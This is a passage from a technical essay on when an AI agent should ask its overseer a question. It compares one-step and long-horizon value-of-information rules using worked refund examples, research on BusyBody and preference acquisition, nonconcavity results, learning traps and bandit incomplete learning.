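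This is good evidence for weighing the loss from a probe against its benefit, which the uncertainty rule does not do. It does not test whether long horizons are better than short ones, because Kapoor and Horvitz fixed $k$ at the length of the whole sequence and never ran the system with a smaller value. With $k = 1$, the system would probably almost never have probed. Holding back an alert from a busy user avoids a loss of 4, and a probe causes a loss of at least 1, so a single reply would have to raise the average value per alert by at least 1, a quarter of the most that any alert could gain.

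In their follow-up field study, *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) installed BusyBody on office computers for two weeks and analysed data from 37 people, each assigned one of four probing rules. The decision-theoretic rule, now with a 30-minute horizon, averaged 16 probes a day, which was not statistically significantly different from the uncertainty rule's 20 or random probing's 21. A fourth rule used the same costs and horizon but could also set aside old replies that conflicted with the present situation and bring them back when they fitted again. It averaged fewer than five probes a day and sent 36 per person over the two weeks, compared with 169 for the version without this ability, with similar accuracy (70% and 71%).

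The groups had only nine or ten people each, but this last difference was significant, and it matters for counting how often an answer can be reused. People move between the office, meetings and home, and their replies about being busy mean different things in each. A system that pools all the replies, or lets old ones lapse, has to keep asking for information it has already received.

### Preferences that only reuse justifies

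A direct comparison between counting the present task and counting later ones came in October 2026, in a preprint. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, consider a web agent that books travel, shops and schedules meetings for the same person over many months. They define the *prospective personalization value* of a missing preference $m$ at step $t$ as

$$\mathrm{PPV}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_{t+1} + G_{t+2} + \dots + G_T\big] - C(m)$$

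Here $G_k$ is how much better the agent would do on task $k$ if it knew the preference, and $T$ is the last task. $C(m)$ is the one-time burden on the user, which combines effort with the risk of disclosing personal information. The sum starts at the next task because Wang and colleagues assign improvements on the current task to ordinary clarifying questions.

In their example, asking about a seat preference has a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking therefore gives a net loss of 0.10 if the answer is used for only one booking, but a net benefit of 0.05 if it is used for four, because the improvements add up to 0.20.

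Proposition 1 of the paper generalizes this. An agent that values only the current task never asks about a preference whose gain stays below the cost at every task the agent reaches, however long the deployment lasts, because it asks only when the current gain exceeds the cost. The proposition also states that PPV is positive exactly when the summed gains exceed the cost. If the gain is equal on every relevant task, this means more than $C/g$ expected uses. Wang and colleagues call the result "an elementary consequence of the definitions" and use it to identify a class of *amortization-dependent* preferences, where no single task justifies the question but all of them together do. How common these preferences are is an empirical question.

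To find out, the researchers built ActiveWebPref, a simulated environment with 16 kinds of task, from booking flights to choosing gifts. Each synthetic user has a sequence of 20 tasks and 27 attributes, about half of which are hidden from the agent at the start. A program scores every choice from 0 to 1 against the user's true preferences, so they can calculate exactly what a missing answer would have been worth. The main test set has 180 users.

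Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), uses the small language model Qwen3-8B to identify missing preferences and forecast which kinds of task will come up. For each preference, ordinary code solves a few sample tasks of each kind with and without the answer, averaging over the answers the user might give. The code multiplies the gain from having the answer by the expected number of such tasks, then subtracts the cost of asking. The agent asks the questions with the highest return per unit of cost, within a budget for each interaction. The one-step comparison uses the same solver, beliefs and costs, but counts only the gain on the current task. APA also gets one opportunity to ask before the first task arrives.

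Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences fitted the budget and were worth more than the effort and disclosure needed to acquire them. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were amortization-dependent, meaning that a single use would not justify asking. Over 10 tasks the share was 21.2%. The one-step rule acquired 10 of the 198 (5.1%) and APA acquired 159 (80.3%). These shares depend on the penalties the researchers assigned to effort and disclosure. If the penalties were close to zero, a single use would justify almost all the useful questions.

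Acquiring more of these preferences is not necessarily better. Wang and colleagues also ran an oracle, a planner that knows the hidden answers and the actual future tasks, and it acquired only 89 of the 198 (44.9%). The comparison puts APA at a disadvantage, because the oracle can skip a question when the true answer would not change anything. Even so, APA acquired more of these preferences than the oracle, but they added less to its task scores (0.307 per user, compared with 0.369 for the oracle, before subtracting the penalty for asking).

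The fairer measure is net utility, the total score on all tasks minus the penalty for asking. Among the 120 users with at least one amortization-dependent preference, APA scored 0.263 higher than the one-step rule over 20 tasks (p = 0.021 after correction for multiple comparisons). The gain is about 2% of the one-step rule's total of 13.46. Over 10 tasks, the advantage among the 71 such users was 0.148, which was not significant. The advantage among all 180 users over 10 tasks was 0.091, which was only close to significant (p = 0.06).

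The researchers also built a second test set by generating 16,560 users and keeping the 60 with the most amortization-dependent preferences. The table shows APA's advantage over the one-step rule on both sets. Asterisks mark advantages that were significant after correction across horizons.

| Number of tasks | Main test set, 180 users | Selected users, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | −0.017 |
| 3 | −0.021 | −0.015 |
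| 5 | −0.004 | +0.030 |
| 10 | +0.091 | +0.354* |
| 20 | +0.175 | +1.296* |

On the main test set, the advantage of counting later uses was not significant at any single horizon, but its growth of 0.186 between 1 task and 20 was (p = 0.033). The advantage at 20 tasks was large for the selected users, but they were chosen to be extreme cases. With five tasks or fewer, counting later uses made no reliable difference for either group, as one would expect when few answers can be useful enough later to justify asking.

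It is less clear which part of APA produces the benefit. When the researchers replaced its forecast of future tasks with the assumption that all kinds were equally likely, net utility over 10 tasks went from 6.755 to 6.760. They suggest that the benchmark may be so regular that a uniform guess is nearly right, or that the small model may forecast poorly. They also tried a simpler method that ranks questions by the most they could improve any one kind of task, regardless of how often that kind comes up. This method has no rule for when to stop asking, so they gave it APA's question budget for each user. It trailed APA by 0.072, a small but statistically significant gap, and by 0.114 on the selected users, which was not significant. Counting future uses may therefore matter more for deciding how much to ask than which questions to ask first.

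These results come from simulated users who give exact answers and do not change their minds. Real people answer vaguely, find questions annoying and develop new tastes. Vague answers and changing tastes would reduce the number of later decisions that an answer improves. The experiments also used a single small model on synthetic tasks. A longer horizon justifies collecting more personal information, so the penalty on disclosure matters a lot. Wang and colleagues include one but do not present it as a calibrated privacy guarantee.

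Counting later uses need not mean asking sooner. The oracle never acquired any of the 198 preferences before the first task that could use it. It was set to wait whenever waiting cost nothing, so early questions might have done equally well, but they were not necessary. For a seat preference, the agent can wait for the first flight booking and then ask, as long as it counts the later flights when it decides. In the refund example the first relevant decision is also the first decision, so the best time to ask is immediately. (Whether one-step rules fall short mainly at the start of a deployment is a separate question.)

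The logs show why the one-step rule acquired ten amortization-dependent preferences despite Proposition 1. The researchers had classified each preference by its value given what the agent knew at the start, but that value could change as the agent learned more. For one user, knowing the preferred cuisine would initially have added at most 0.070 to any dining task, just below the cost of 0.075. After the agent learned how far the user was willing to travel to a restaurant, the same knowledge was worth 0.095, so the agent asked under the one-step rule. The gain per use in the break-even rule therefore depends on which other answers the agent already has.

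## Why can one answer look worthless when several together are not?

The break-even rule multiplies the gain from one answer by the number of decisions that will use it. If the gain from one answer is zero, the product is zero however long the deployment lasts. The gain can be zero when an agent is already fairly confident and its overseer sometimes replies wrongly, because no single reply would then change what the agent does, though two or three together might.

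### Two replies that matter only together

The late refunds example again has payoffs of +1 for paying with approval and −5 for paying without it, and a query cost of 1. The agent should pay whenever the probability of approval is above 5/6, about 0.833. Suppose this probability starts at 0.97, and the overseer answers in a hurry, so each reply has only a 0.8 chance of matching what they really want. The errors are independent.

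A 0.97 probability of approval is equivalent to odds of about 32 to 1. A "no" is four times as likely if the overseer disapproves (0.8) as if they approve (0.2), so each "no" divides the odds by four. The agent stops paying when the odds fall below 5 to 1.

| Replies so far | Odds of approval | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 to 1 | 0.97 | Pay |
| One "no" | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | Pay |
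| Two "no"s | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | Decline |

A "yes" would only make the agent more confident, so it would pay after one query whatever the reply, and the value of information from that query is exactly zero. Dividing the query cost by the number of requests worked when the overseer was always right, but it doesn't help here because the cost per request is still greater than zero.

Now let the agent ask once, and ask again only if the first reply is "no". The first reply is "no" with probability $0.97 \times 0.2 + 0.03 \times 0.8 = 0.218$, so the plan takes 1.218 queries on average. The chance of two "no"s is 0.0388 with an overseer who in fact approves and 0.0192 with one who does not. Declining after two "no"s therefore improves the expected result on each request by

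$$5 \times 0.0192 - 1 \times 0.0388 = 0.0572$$

Over $N$ requests the plan is worth $0.0572N - 1.218$, which is positive from 22 requests on. An agent that always asked twice would need 35 requests. The plan can be improved, since after two "no"s it may be better to check again before turning every customer away. If the agent can ask without limit, asking is worthwhile from 16 requests on, and it makes about 1.7 queries on average.

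The one-step agent would ask the second question, but it never reaches it because it won't ask the first. At 0.89, another "no" would change its decision, and a query is worth 0.26 per request, enough to cover the query cost over four requests.

If replies are 80% reliable, a single reply can change the agent's action only if the agent's probability of approval before it asks is between about 0.56 and 0.95. Outside that range, the one-step value of asking is zero, and an agent that predicts its overseer well will often be outside it.

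This depends on the overseer's errors being independent. If the overseer misreads the request the same way both times, the second "no" adds no information. An agent that wants an independent second answer may have to word the question differently or ask on another day.

### Which mistakes a one-step rule can make

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved several general results about this kind of short-sightedness. They had game-playing programs in mind, which run simulations before choosing a move, but the mathematics applies equally to queries. The agent gathers evidence at a cost of $c$ per item, then stops and commits to one option. Write $s$ for the evidence so far and $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected value of option $i$. Stopping is worth $\max_i \mu_i(s)$. The one-step, or myopic, value of query $E$ is

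$$Q^m(s, E) = \mathbb{E}\big[-c + \max_i \mu_i(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ includes the reply. The one-step policy takes whichever is best, stopping or one of the queries.

Their Theorem 7 is that the optimal policy gathers evidence in any state where the one-step policy does. Let $Q^*(s, E)$ be the value of asking $E$ and then continuing optimally. One way to continue is to stop, so $Q^m(s,E) \le Q^*(s,E)$. Stopping immediately is worth the same under both policies, so if $Q^m(s,E)$ is greater than the value of stopping, $Q^*(s,E)$ is too.

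In this model, the one-step rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues explain that it often does stop too early because changing a decision can take more than one piece of evidence. The theorem does not guarantee that the one-step rule picks the right query, since the optimal policy may start with a different one. It also assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate, so it is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that agents with poorly calibrated probabilities asked too many questions. Finally, it covers a single decision, or a batch treated as one, whereas in a stream of decisions the agent can also ask later.

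Theorem 9 shows that if the agent cannot leave a set of states by gathering more evidence, and the one-step policy stops in every one of them, then the optimal policy does too. This holds because, in any plan that starts in the set and has a maximum number of queries, the last query comes in a state where one more is not worth making, so removing it cannot make the plan worse. The query before it is then the last and can be removed for the same reason, and so on until none remain.

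With a single refund at stake, no query is worth its cost at any belief, so the condition holds and the agent is right not to ask. Over 22 refunds the condition fails, because the one-step policy stops at a belief of 0.97, but one "no" would move the belief to 0.89, where the same policy asks.

Hay and colleagues use Theorem 9 to limit how much evidence an optimal agent can want. Suppose an agent must choose between a standard reply to customers, which satisfies the overseer with known frequency $\lambda$, and a new reply whose frequency could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Each query gets the overseer's verdict on one use of the new reply. After $n$ verdicts, one more can add at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$ to the expected value. This bound only shrinks as $n$ grows, so once it is no larger than $c$ the one-step policy stops in every state the agent can still reach. By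 Theorem 9 the optimal policy stops as well, which means that it never asks for more than

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3 \;\le\; \frac{1}{4c} - 3$$

verdicts (Theorem 10). If a query costs 0.01, where satisfying the overseer is worth 1, the limit is 22 verdicts. With a standard reply that already works 90% of the time, it is 6.

Not every problem has such a maximum, but by Theorem 5 the optimal policy's expected number of queries is always at most the value of perfect information divided by the query cost. In the refund example, perfect information is worth 0.15 per request, so over 16 requests the limit is 2.4 queries, and the best policy uses about 1.7. A single run can use many more, because a "no" followed by a "yes" puts the agent back at 0.97 with the same reason to ask.

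In simulations of a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, the one-step policy's results stopped improving as the penalty for each sample fell, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. A policy that could plan many samples of one option did significantly better. Lowering the burden on the overseer may therefore do little for a one-step agent if it calculates a value of zero for most of the queries it skips.

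### Why the first bit of information is often worth nothing

Suppose the agent in the refund example had to decide in advance how many replies to ask for. The table shows what each number of replies would be worth per request, before subtracting the query cost.

| Replies bought in advance | Value per request | Added by the last reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.012 |
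| 4 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Certain knowledge | 0.15 | |

(The fourth reply adds more than the third because an agent with three replies declines only if all of them are "no", while an agent with four can tolerate one "yes".)

Economists call this pattern a *nonconcavity* in the value of information. If the value were concave, each extra unit would add no more than the one before it, so an agent that found the first unit not worth acquiring could safely skip the rest. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under conditions that look fairly mild, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. If some larger amount is useful, the value must therefore rise at an increasing rate somewhere.

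*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that the theorem requires the probabilities of the possible replies to change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The best action must also change continuously, starting from one that is best whatever the reply. With very little information, the agent then does almost what it would have done anyway, and an unchanged action has the same expected value as before when averaged over the replies. As a result, when information has a positive price per unit, people buy either a substantial amount or none, and a small change in price can switch them from one to the other.

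Chade and Schlee show that if the value of information minus its cost first falls and then rises as the amount of information grows, it will still do so when information is measured on any other scale that keeps the amounts in the same order.

Their counterexamples are more useful for an agent, because they show when a little information is valuable. One is exact indifference. If the agent thought approval had a probability of exactly 5/6, even a very unreliable reply would break the tie. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that exact indifference should be rare in real life. Another counterexample is information that usually reveals nothing but occasionally settles the question. For example, an overseer might ignore nine queries out of ten but always be right when they reply. With the approval probability at 0.97, querying this overseer is worth 0.015 per refund, while querying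 the hurried overseer, who always replies and is right 80% of the time, is worth nothing.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalizes this difference. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, for instance by the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many kinds of reply contain the same amount. If the agent gets the kind that is best for its decision, the value of information is concave and even the smallest amount is worth something, because the agent can always get half the information, and half the value, by tossing a coin and running the full inquiry only on heads. If the agent gets the worst kind, a small amount is worth nothing at almost every starting belief.

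In the refund example, one reply from the hurried overseer reduces entropy by the same amount, on average, as an 18% chance of learning the truth for certain. Yet the reply is worth zero, while the 18% chance is worth 0.027 per request. An agent can rarely choose how reliable its overseer is, but it can choose what to ask. When it is already confident, a question with a small chance of a decisive answer is better than one that is certain to give only a weak hint.

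Information that the agent expects to receive later can also make a query worthwhile now. *Free Information Acquisition* finds that the promise of free information in the future can lead a decision-maker to acquire more than they otherwise would. Suppose the refund agent knows that a colleague of the overseer will give an equally reliable opinion, free of charge, before any refund goes out. That opinion is worth nothing by itself. A query to the overseer now supplies the other half of a useful pair, and it is worthwhile from 18 requests on. (If the agent can wait for the colleague's opinion and query only after a "no", four requests are enough.)

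A nonconcave value also affects how an agent should divide its queries among topics. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study how to divide a fixed number of measurements among several alternatives to find the best one. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure all of them equally. An agent with ten queries and ten equally unfamiliar kinds of request may therefore do better to use all its queries on three kinds than to ask once about each. Frazier and Powell also show that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that extra measurements have diminishing returns once each alternative has been measured enough times.

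A one-step rule needs diminishing returns for a performance guarantee. In *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, Wang and Powell (2016) bound the performance of a one-step rule for choosing measurements, assuming that the value of information is *submodular*, meaning that a measurement adds less the more the agent already has. They show that this holds for two alternatives in their setting, but it does not hold for two alternatives in general. The refund agent has two, pay or decline, and its second reply is worth more than its first.

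### When one-step choice among questions is optimal

Results are much more favourable for a related problem, in which the agent will gather a fixed amount of information anyway and chooses only the source. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) considers a decision-maker who cares about one unknown quantity and makes $B$ observations in each period, divided among $K$ sources. Each source reports a mixture of this and other unknowns, with random error, and the unknowns and errors are all normally distributed. The myopic rule picks the observations that most reduce uncertainty about the quantity of interest by the end of the current period.

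An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Information Acquisition from Multiple Sources* (2017), works through a simple case that fits an overseer well. Suppose an agent wants to know the overseer's considered standard, but quick replies have a constant, unknown slant. At each step it can get a quick reply (R) or measure the slant (M), perhaps by asking the overseer to reconsider an old case. Suppose also that the one-step rule gives the order R, R, R, M. A second agent thinks ahead and starts with M, then follows the one-step rule, which gives M, R, R, R. After four steps both agents have the same information. At every earlier step, the one-step agent has an R where the other has an M. It chose that R as the more informative of the two, so it knows at least as much about the standard, and thinking ahead gains nothing at any step.

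Liang and colleagues extend this argument to every *separable* environment, where an observation from one source doesn't alter how the other sources compare with each other. The myopic rule is then optimal from the start for any $B$. In any other environment, it is also optimal from the start if $B \ge 8(R+1)K^{1.5}$, where $R$ is larger when the initial beliefs are more precise or more correlated. With three independent unknowns, each as variable as the error in one observation, the formula requires 84 observations per period, so this condition gives no assurance for an agent that asks its overseer one or two questions at a time.

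The myopic rule can go wrong when sources complement each other, meaning that information from one makes information from another more useful. In one example, there are three independent unknowns with variance 1, and the decision-maker wants to know $\theta_1$. One source reports $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, another $\theta_2 - \theta_3$ and another $\theta_3$, each with an error of variance 1. The best way to divide five observations among these sources is 4, 1 and 0, which leaves a variance of 0.478 for $\theta_1$. The best way to divide six is 3, 2 and 1, which leaves 0.455, but someone who has already observed the first source four times can do no better than 0.459, a small loss. As observations accumulate, the decision-maker's beliefs about what the sources report become nearly independent and the complementarity fades. For almost all combinations of sources, the optimal strategy becomes myopic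 after a finite number of periods.

This does not contradict Hay and colleagues, because the decision-maker here does not choose how much information to gather. Liang and colleagues add that choice in an extension. They find that choosing sources myopically is still optimal under the same conditions, but say that choosing the number of observations myopically probably is not. The refund agent has only one source, so it can't choose the wrong one, but it makes no queries when it should make one or two.

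Their rule also ranks sources by how much they reduce uncertainty, rather than by their effect on the next decision. Every informative reply reduces uncertainty, so the ranking still works when no single reply would change what the agent does. An agent can use the one-step reduction in uncertainty to choose its next question, but it needs a different calculation to decide whether to ask at all.

### Learning traps

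When there are more sources than unknowns, a decision-maker does not need every source, and one that looks only one step ahead can settle permanently on the wrong ones. Liang and Mu (2018), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, study a series of people who each make one observation, combine it with all earlier ones to make a prediction, and care only about that prediction. A single agent that always looks one step ahead would choose the same way.

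Put in terms of an overseer, their main example could go as follows. The agent wants to know how strict the overseer is, $\omega$, and has three kinds of question:

- a plain verdict, which reports $\omega$ plus an error
- a numerical score, which reports $3\omega + b$ plus an error, where $b$ is how generously this overseer scores everything
- a score for a neutral reference item, which reports only $b$ plus an error

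All the errors have variance 1, and the agent initially considers $\omega$ and $b$ unrelated. A score is three times as sensitive to strictness as a verdict. As an estimate of $\omega$, it has an error variance of $(v+1)/9$, where $v$ is the agent's uncertainty about $b$. If $v$ is above 8, this is greater than the verdict's error variance of 1, so the verdict is the better single question. The reference item gives no information about $\omega$ by itself. The agent therefore asks for a verdict, which leaves $v$ unchanged, so the comparison has the same result every later time.

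Subtracting a reference score from an ordinary score removes $b$ and leaves an estimate of $\omega$ with an error variance of 2/9, compared with 1/2 for two verdicts. An agent that alternated between scores and reference items would therefore learn 2.25 times as fast in the long run, and an agent that compared pairs of questions would see the advantage immediately. If $v$ starts below 8, even the one-step agent asks for a score first. The reference item then becomes the most useful question, and the agent alternates between the two from then on.

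Liang and Mu show when such traps can occur. They call a set of sources complementary if the whole set can reveal $\omega$ but could not if any one source were removed. If no complementary set has fewer sources than there are unknowns, a one-step agent eventually uses the best sources in the best proportions, whatever its starting belief. Learning $\omega$ then requires learning about everything that distorts the sources, so the agent eventually judges all of them correctly. A smaller complementary set can become a trap. The plain verdict is a complementary set with one member, and there are two unknowns, so the agent can learn $\omega$ without ever learning $b$. Without that option there would be no trap, so adding a kind of question can make a one-step agent learn more slowly.

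How much a trap matters depends on whether the overseer's strictness changes. If it is fixed, the agent in the example still learns it eventually from plain verdicts, and the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If it drifts, the agent has to keep learning, and Liang and Mu show that the average loss can then be arbitrarily large. They suggest two remedies. One is to provide enough free information of the right kinds, such as a batch of reference scores before deployment. The other is to reward the people making the observations for predictions that draw on many periods of information, which gives them a reason to ask questions that are useful only in combination.

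## Do one-step rules ask too little early in deployment?

The one-step agent asks too little over the twenty refund requests, but a single example can't show that one-step agents do so in general. Under five assumptions, however, they can err in only one direction. In any given state of belief, a one-step agent never asks where the best policy would act on its prediction. (The best policy is the one with the highest expected total over the whole deployment, after subtracting query costs.)

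### Why the error goes one way

Cases arrive one at a time, and the agent must act on each before it sees the next. Hay and colleagues prove the same claim for a single decision (Theorem 7), so a stream of cases needs its own proof. As before, $V_t(b)$ is the expected value of the best action on case $t$ at belief $b$, and $b_y$ is the belief after reply $y$. $W_{t+1}(b)$ is the best policy's expected total from all the cases after $t$ if it reaches them with belief $b$.

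An agent that acts on its prediction expects $V_t(b) + W_{t+1}(b)$. An agent that asks first expects $-c + \mathbb{E}[V_t(b_y)] + \mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(b_y)]$. The difference between asking and acting is therefore

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V_t(b_y)] - V_t(b) - c}_{\text{present case}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(b_y)] - W_{t+1}(b)}_{\text{later cases}}$$

A one-step agent calculates the present-case term and asks if it is positive. To prove the claim, we need to show that the later-cases term can't be negative. Take the plan that the best policy would follow on the later cases at belief $b$. An agent that has heard a reply can still follow that plan and disregard the reply. On average it then expects exactly $W_{t+1}(b)$, because its updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reply, average out to $b$. The best plan for each reply does at least this well, so the later-cases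 term is zero or more. If asking already pays on the present case, it pays in the long run too. (With several kinds of query, the best policy might ask a different question, but it would still ask something.)

The benefit of asking for later cases can be large enough to outweigh a loss on the present case. The one-step agent doesn't count that benefit, so it asks too little in these situations, acting where the best policy would ask.

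The proof compares two futures that differ only in what the agent knows and in one payment of $c$. This requires the following assumptions:

- **Constant query cost.** The cost may vary from one case to the next for outside reasons, but a query now must not make later queries more expensive, as it would with an overseer who gets tired of questions.
- **No shared limit on queries.** If the agent has ten queries for the month, asking now leaves fewer for later cases, and $W_{t+1}$ is no longer the same function in both futures.
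- **No free feedback.** If the overseer corrects mistakes only when the agent acts without asking, then acting is informative too, and the agent that asked may not be the better informed of the two. Feedback that arrives either way does not affect the proof.
- **A correct overseer model.** The agent's forecast of the replies must be accurate, or the gains it expects from asking may not exist.
- **Cases unaffected by asking.** The same requests must arrive, and the overseer must want the same things, whether or not the agent asked.

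Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, gives a version of this result for sensors. His system tracks a changing state and chooses between two sensors at every step, minimising a discounted total of usage costs and losses from inaccurate estimates. One sensor is more informative in the sense of *Blackwell dominance*, which means that adding noise to its readings would reproduce the other's. By Theorem VI.1, the more informative sensor is the best choice in the long run if it also has the lower expected cost at the current step. His first example is a choice between taking a measurement and relying on a prediction, which corresponds to the choice between asking the overseer and acting. Because the tracked state can change, the theorem also covers an overseer whose views drift, provided that they drift in the same way whether or not the agent asks.

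The theorem assumes an endless discounted stream. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion under a different condition and extends it to a finite number of steps. Both works stress that the myopic policy is trivial to compute, while the optimal one is intractable. So whenever the one-step calculation favours asking, an agent with an overseer does not need to compute the optimal policy.

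The proof relies on the agent making good use of what it learns. A one-step agent may not, and extra information can leave it worse off. Suppose ten requests are left and the refund stakes are tripled, so that paying is worth +3 with approval and −15 without. At a 0.9 probability of approval, the overseer's answer is worth 1.5 on the present request, so the one-step agent asks immediately and expects $10 \times 2.7 - 1 = 26$. Now suppose it first gets a free hint that moves the probability to 0.85 or 0.95 with equal chance. At 0.85 it still asks, and expects 24.5. At 0.95 the answer is worth only 0.75 on the present request, so it pays all ten refunds without asking and expects 21, compared with 27.5 if it had asked. On average it expects 22.75 with the hint, 3.25 less than without it.

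### Why the gap is widest early

With the stakes tripled and a reliable overseer, a one-step agent asks whenever its probability of approval is between 33% and 93%. That range is the same on every request. The best policy follows the break-even rule, so its range depends on how many requests are left:

| Requests left, including this one | One-step agent asks between | Best policy asks between |
|---|---|---|
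| 20 | 33% and 93% | 1.7% and 99.7% |
| 10 | 33% and 93% | 3.3% and 99.3% |
| 5 | 33% and 93% | 6.7% and 98.7% |
| 2 | 33% and 93% | 17% and 97% |
| 1 | 33% and 93% | 33% and 93% |

The two ranges differ most at the start, when the agent can reuse an answer most often, and coincide on the last request.

The gap also narrows as the agent's model of the overseer improves. An answer can't add more to later requests than certain knowledge would, and certain knowledge adds little when the agent is already nearly certain. Certain knowledge is worth 1.5 per request when the probability of approval is 0.9, but only 0.015 when it is 0.999, so a query would have to inform 67 requests to be worthwhile. An agent that has learned its overseer's views well acts on its predictions under either rule.

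"Early" here means early in a run of cases that depend on the same fact. An agent that meets a new kind of request in its tenth month can ask too little about it, just as it could in its first week. The horizon also need not shrink over time. In an endless stream of requests with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent always has the equivalent of nine later requests ahead of it, so only learning can close the gap between the one-step and long-run value of asking.

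### Asking late and asking less

The claim is about states of belief, and two agents that have asked at different times are usually in different states. Suppose the refund stakes start at their original level and triple from the eleventh request. On each of the first ten requests the answer is worth 0.5, so the one-step agent pays without asking. On the eleventh it is worth 1.5, and the agent asks. It expects

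$$10 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 2.7 - 1 = 30$$

while an agent that asks on the first request expects

$$10 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 2.7 - 1 = 35$$

Each agent makes exactly one query, but the one-step agent makes it ten requests late and loses 0.5 on each of those requests. In the one deployment in ten where the overseer disapproves, it pays ten unwanted refunds before it finds out. Somebody who looked only at the logs from the second half of the deployment would conclude that the one-step agent asks more, because the other agent asked on day one and has no reason to ask again.

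Suppose there is only one kind of query, and both agents draw the overseer's replies from the same list in the same order. Whenever they have received the same number of replies, they hold the same belief, and the best policy then asks about any case that the one-step agent would ask about. At every point in the deployment, the best policy has therefore made at least as many queries as the one-step agent.

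The number of queries an agent makes is a poor measure of whether it under-asks, because an early question can reveal more than a later one would. For example, an overseer might explain her whole policy the first time a late refund comes up, but afterwards only give a verdict on the customer in question. If a one-step agent skips the first question and three high-stakes requests follow, it will ask three times, when one query at the start would have been enough.

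### When the agent never catches up

In the rising-stakes example, the loss stops growing at 5 because the eleventh request is important enough to make the one-step agent ask. With constant stakes, the agent never asks, so its loss compared with asking at the start keeps growing, reaching 9 after twenty requests and 49 after a hundred.

This is an extreme case of what economists call *incomplete learning*. The term comes from *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which models a seller with unknown demand as a multi-armed bandit whose arms are a few possible prices. According to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), Rothschild showed that an optimal seller who discounts future profits has a positive probability of never finding the best price.

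Rothschild's result is about optimal behaviour, so permanent ignorance isn't necessarily a mistake. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found the same in a more general setting. The agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, and learning the whole truth is optimal only in some cases. For example, a refund agent might start with a 99.5% probability that the overseer approves. The answer would be worth 0.025 per request, or 0.5 over twenty requests at the original stakes, so even the best policy never asks. One time in two hundred, this agent pays every refund against the overseer's wishes, but it still isn't asking too little, unlike an agent that starts at 90% and never asks.

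These results depend on discounting. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's finding to a wider class of discounted bandits, where the optimal policy follows the Gittins index, a score for each option that includes the value of learning about it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls the unqualified claim that this rule leads to incomplete learning a "myth". It cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting. An agent that gives all future cases full weight has more reason to keep learning, because a small improvement per case eventually outweighs any fixed loss from learning.

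One-step agents also get stuck when the best policy would not. In a bandit problem, a one-step agent follows the greedy algorithm, always picking the option with the best estimate so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which an agent tries two options once each, and each pays 0 or 1. If the better option happens to pay 0 and the worse one pays 1, the agent chooses the worse one forever. The worse option's average can fall but never reaches zero, and the better option's average stays at zero because the agent never tries it again.

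More initial data doesn't remove the problem. In an exercise from the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an agent first tries each of two options a fixed number of times. The reader must prove that the probability of the agent never trying the second option again is at least of the order of the difference between the options' average rewards. The obvious argument, that the second option might yield no reward in every initial trial, gives a much weaker bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) derives a similar bound for a series of people who each choose what looks best from their predecessors' experience, and extends its results to people who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

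An agent might do better if it knows how the options are related, since trying one could then teach it about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies when such knowledge is enough for a greedy agent to succeed and when the agent can still get stuck on a "decoy", an inferior option that looks best under a wrong hypothesis. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* interprets that work as showing that a greedy agent typically has some chance of failing permanently in an ordinary bandit with a finite number of options.

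Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, show how an agent can get stuck while it is still very uncertain. In one of their examples, a customer offered price $p$ buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which formula is right. At a price of 1, both give a probability of one half, so the seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer is 1, so the seller charges 1 to every customer and never learns which formula is right. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses about 8% or 6% of the achievable revenue per customer, respectively, indefinitely. Harrison and colleagues also show that a myopic seller's prices can converge to an uninformative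 price like this from other starting beliefs.

They also show that the problem can be fixed without a full long-run calculation. Two variants of the myopic policy keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. The variants did so well in simulations that Harrison and colleagues see no practical reason to compute the optimal policy.

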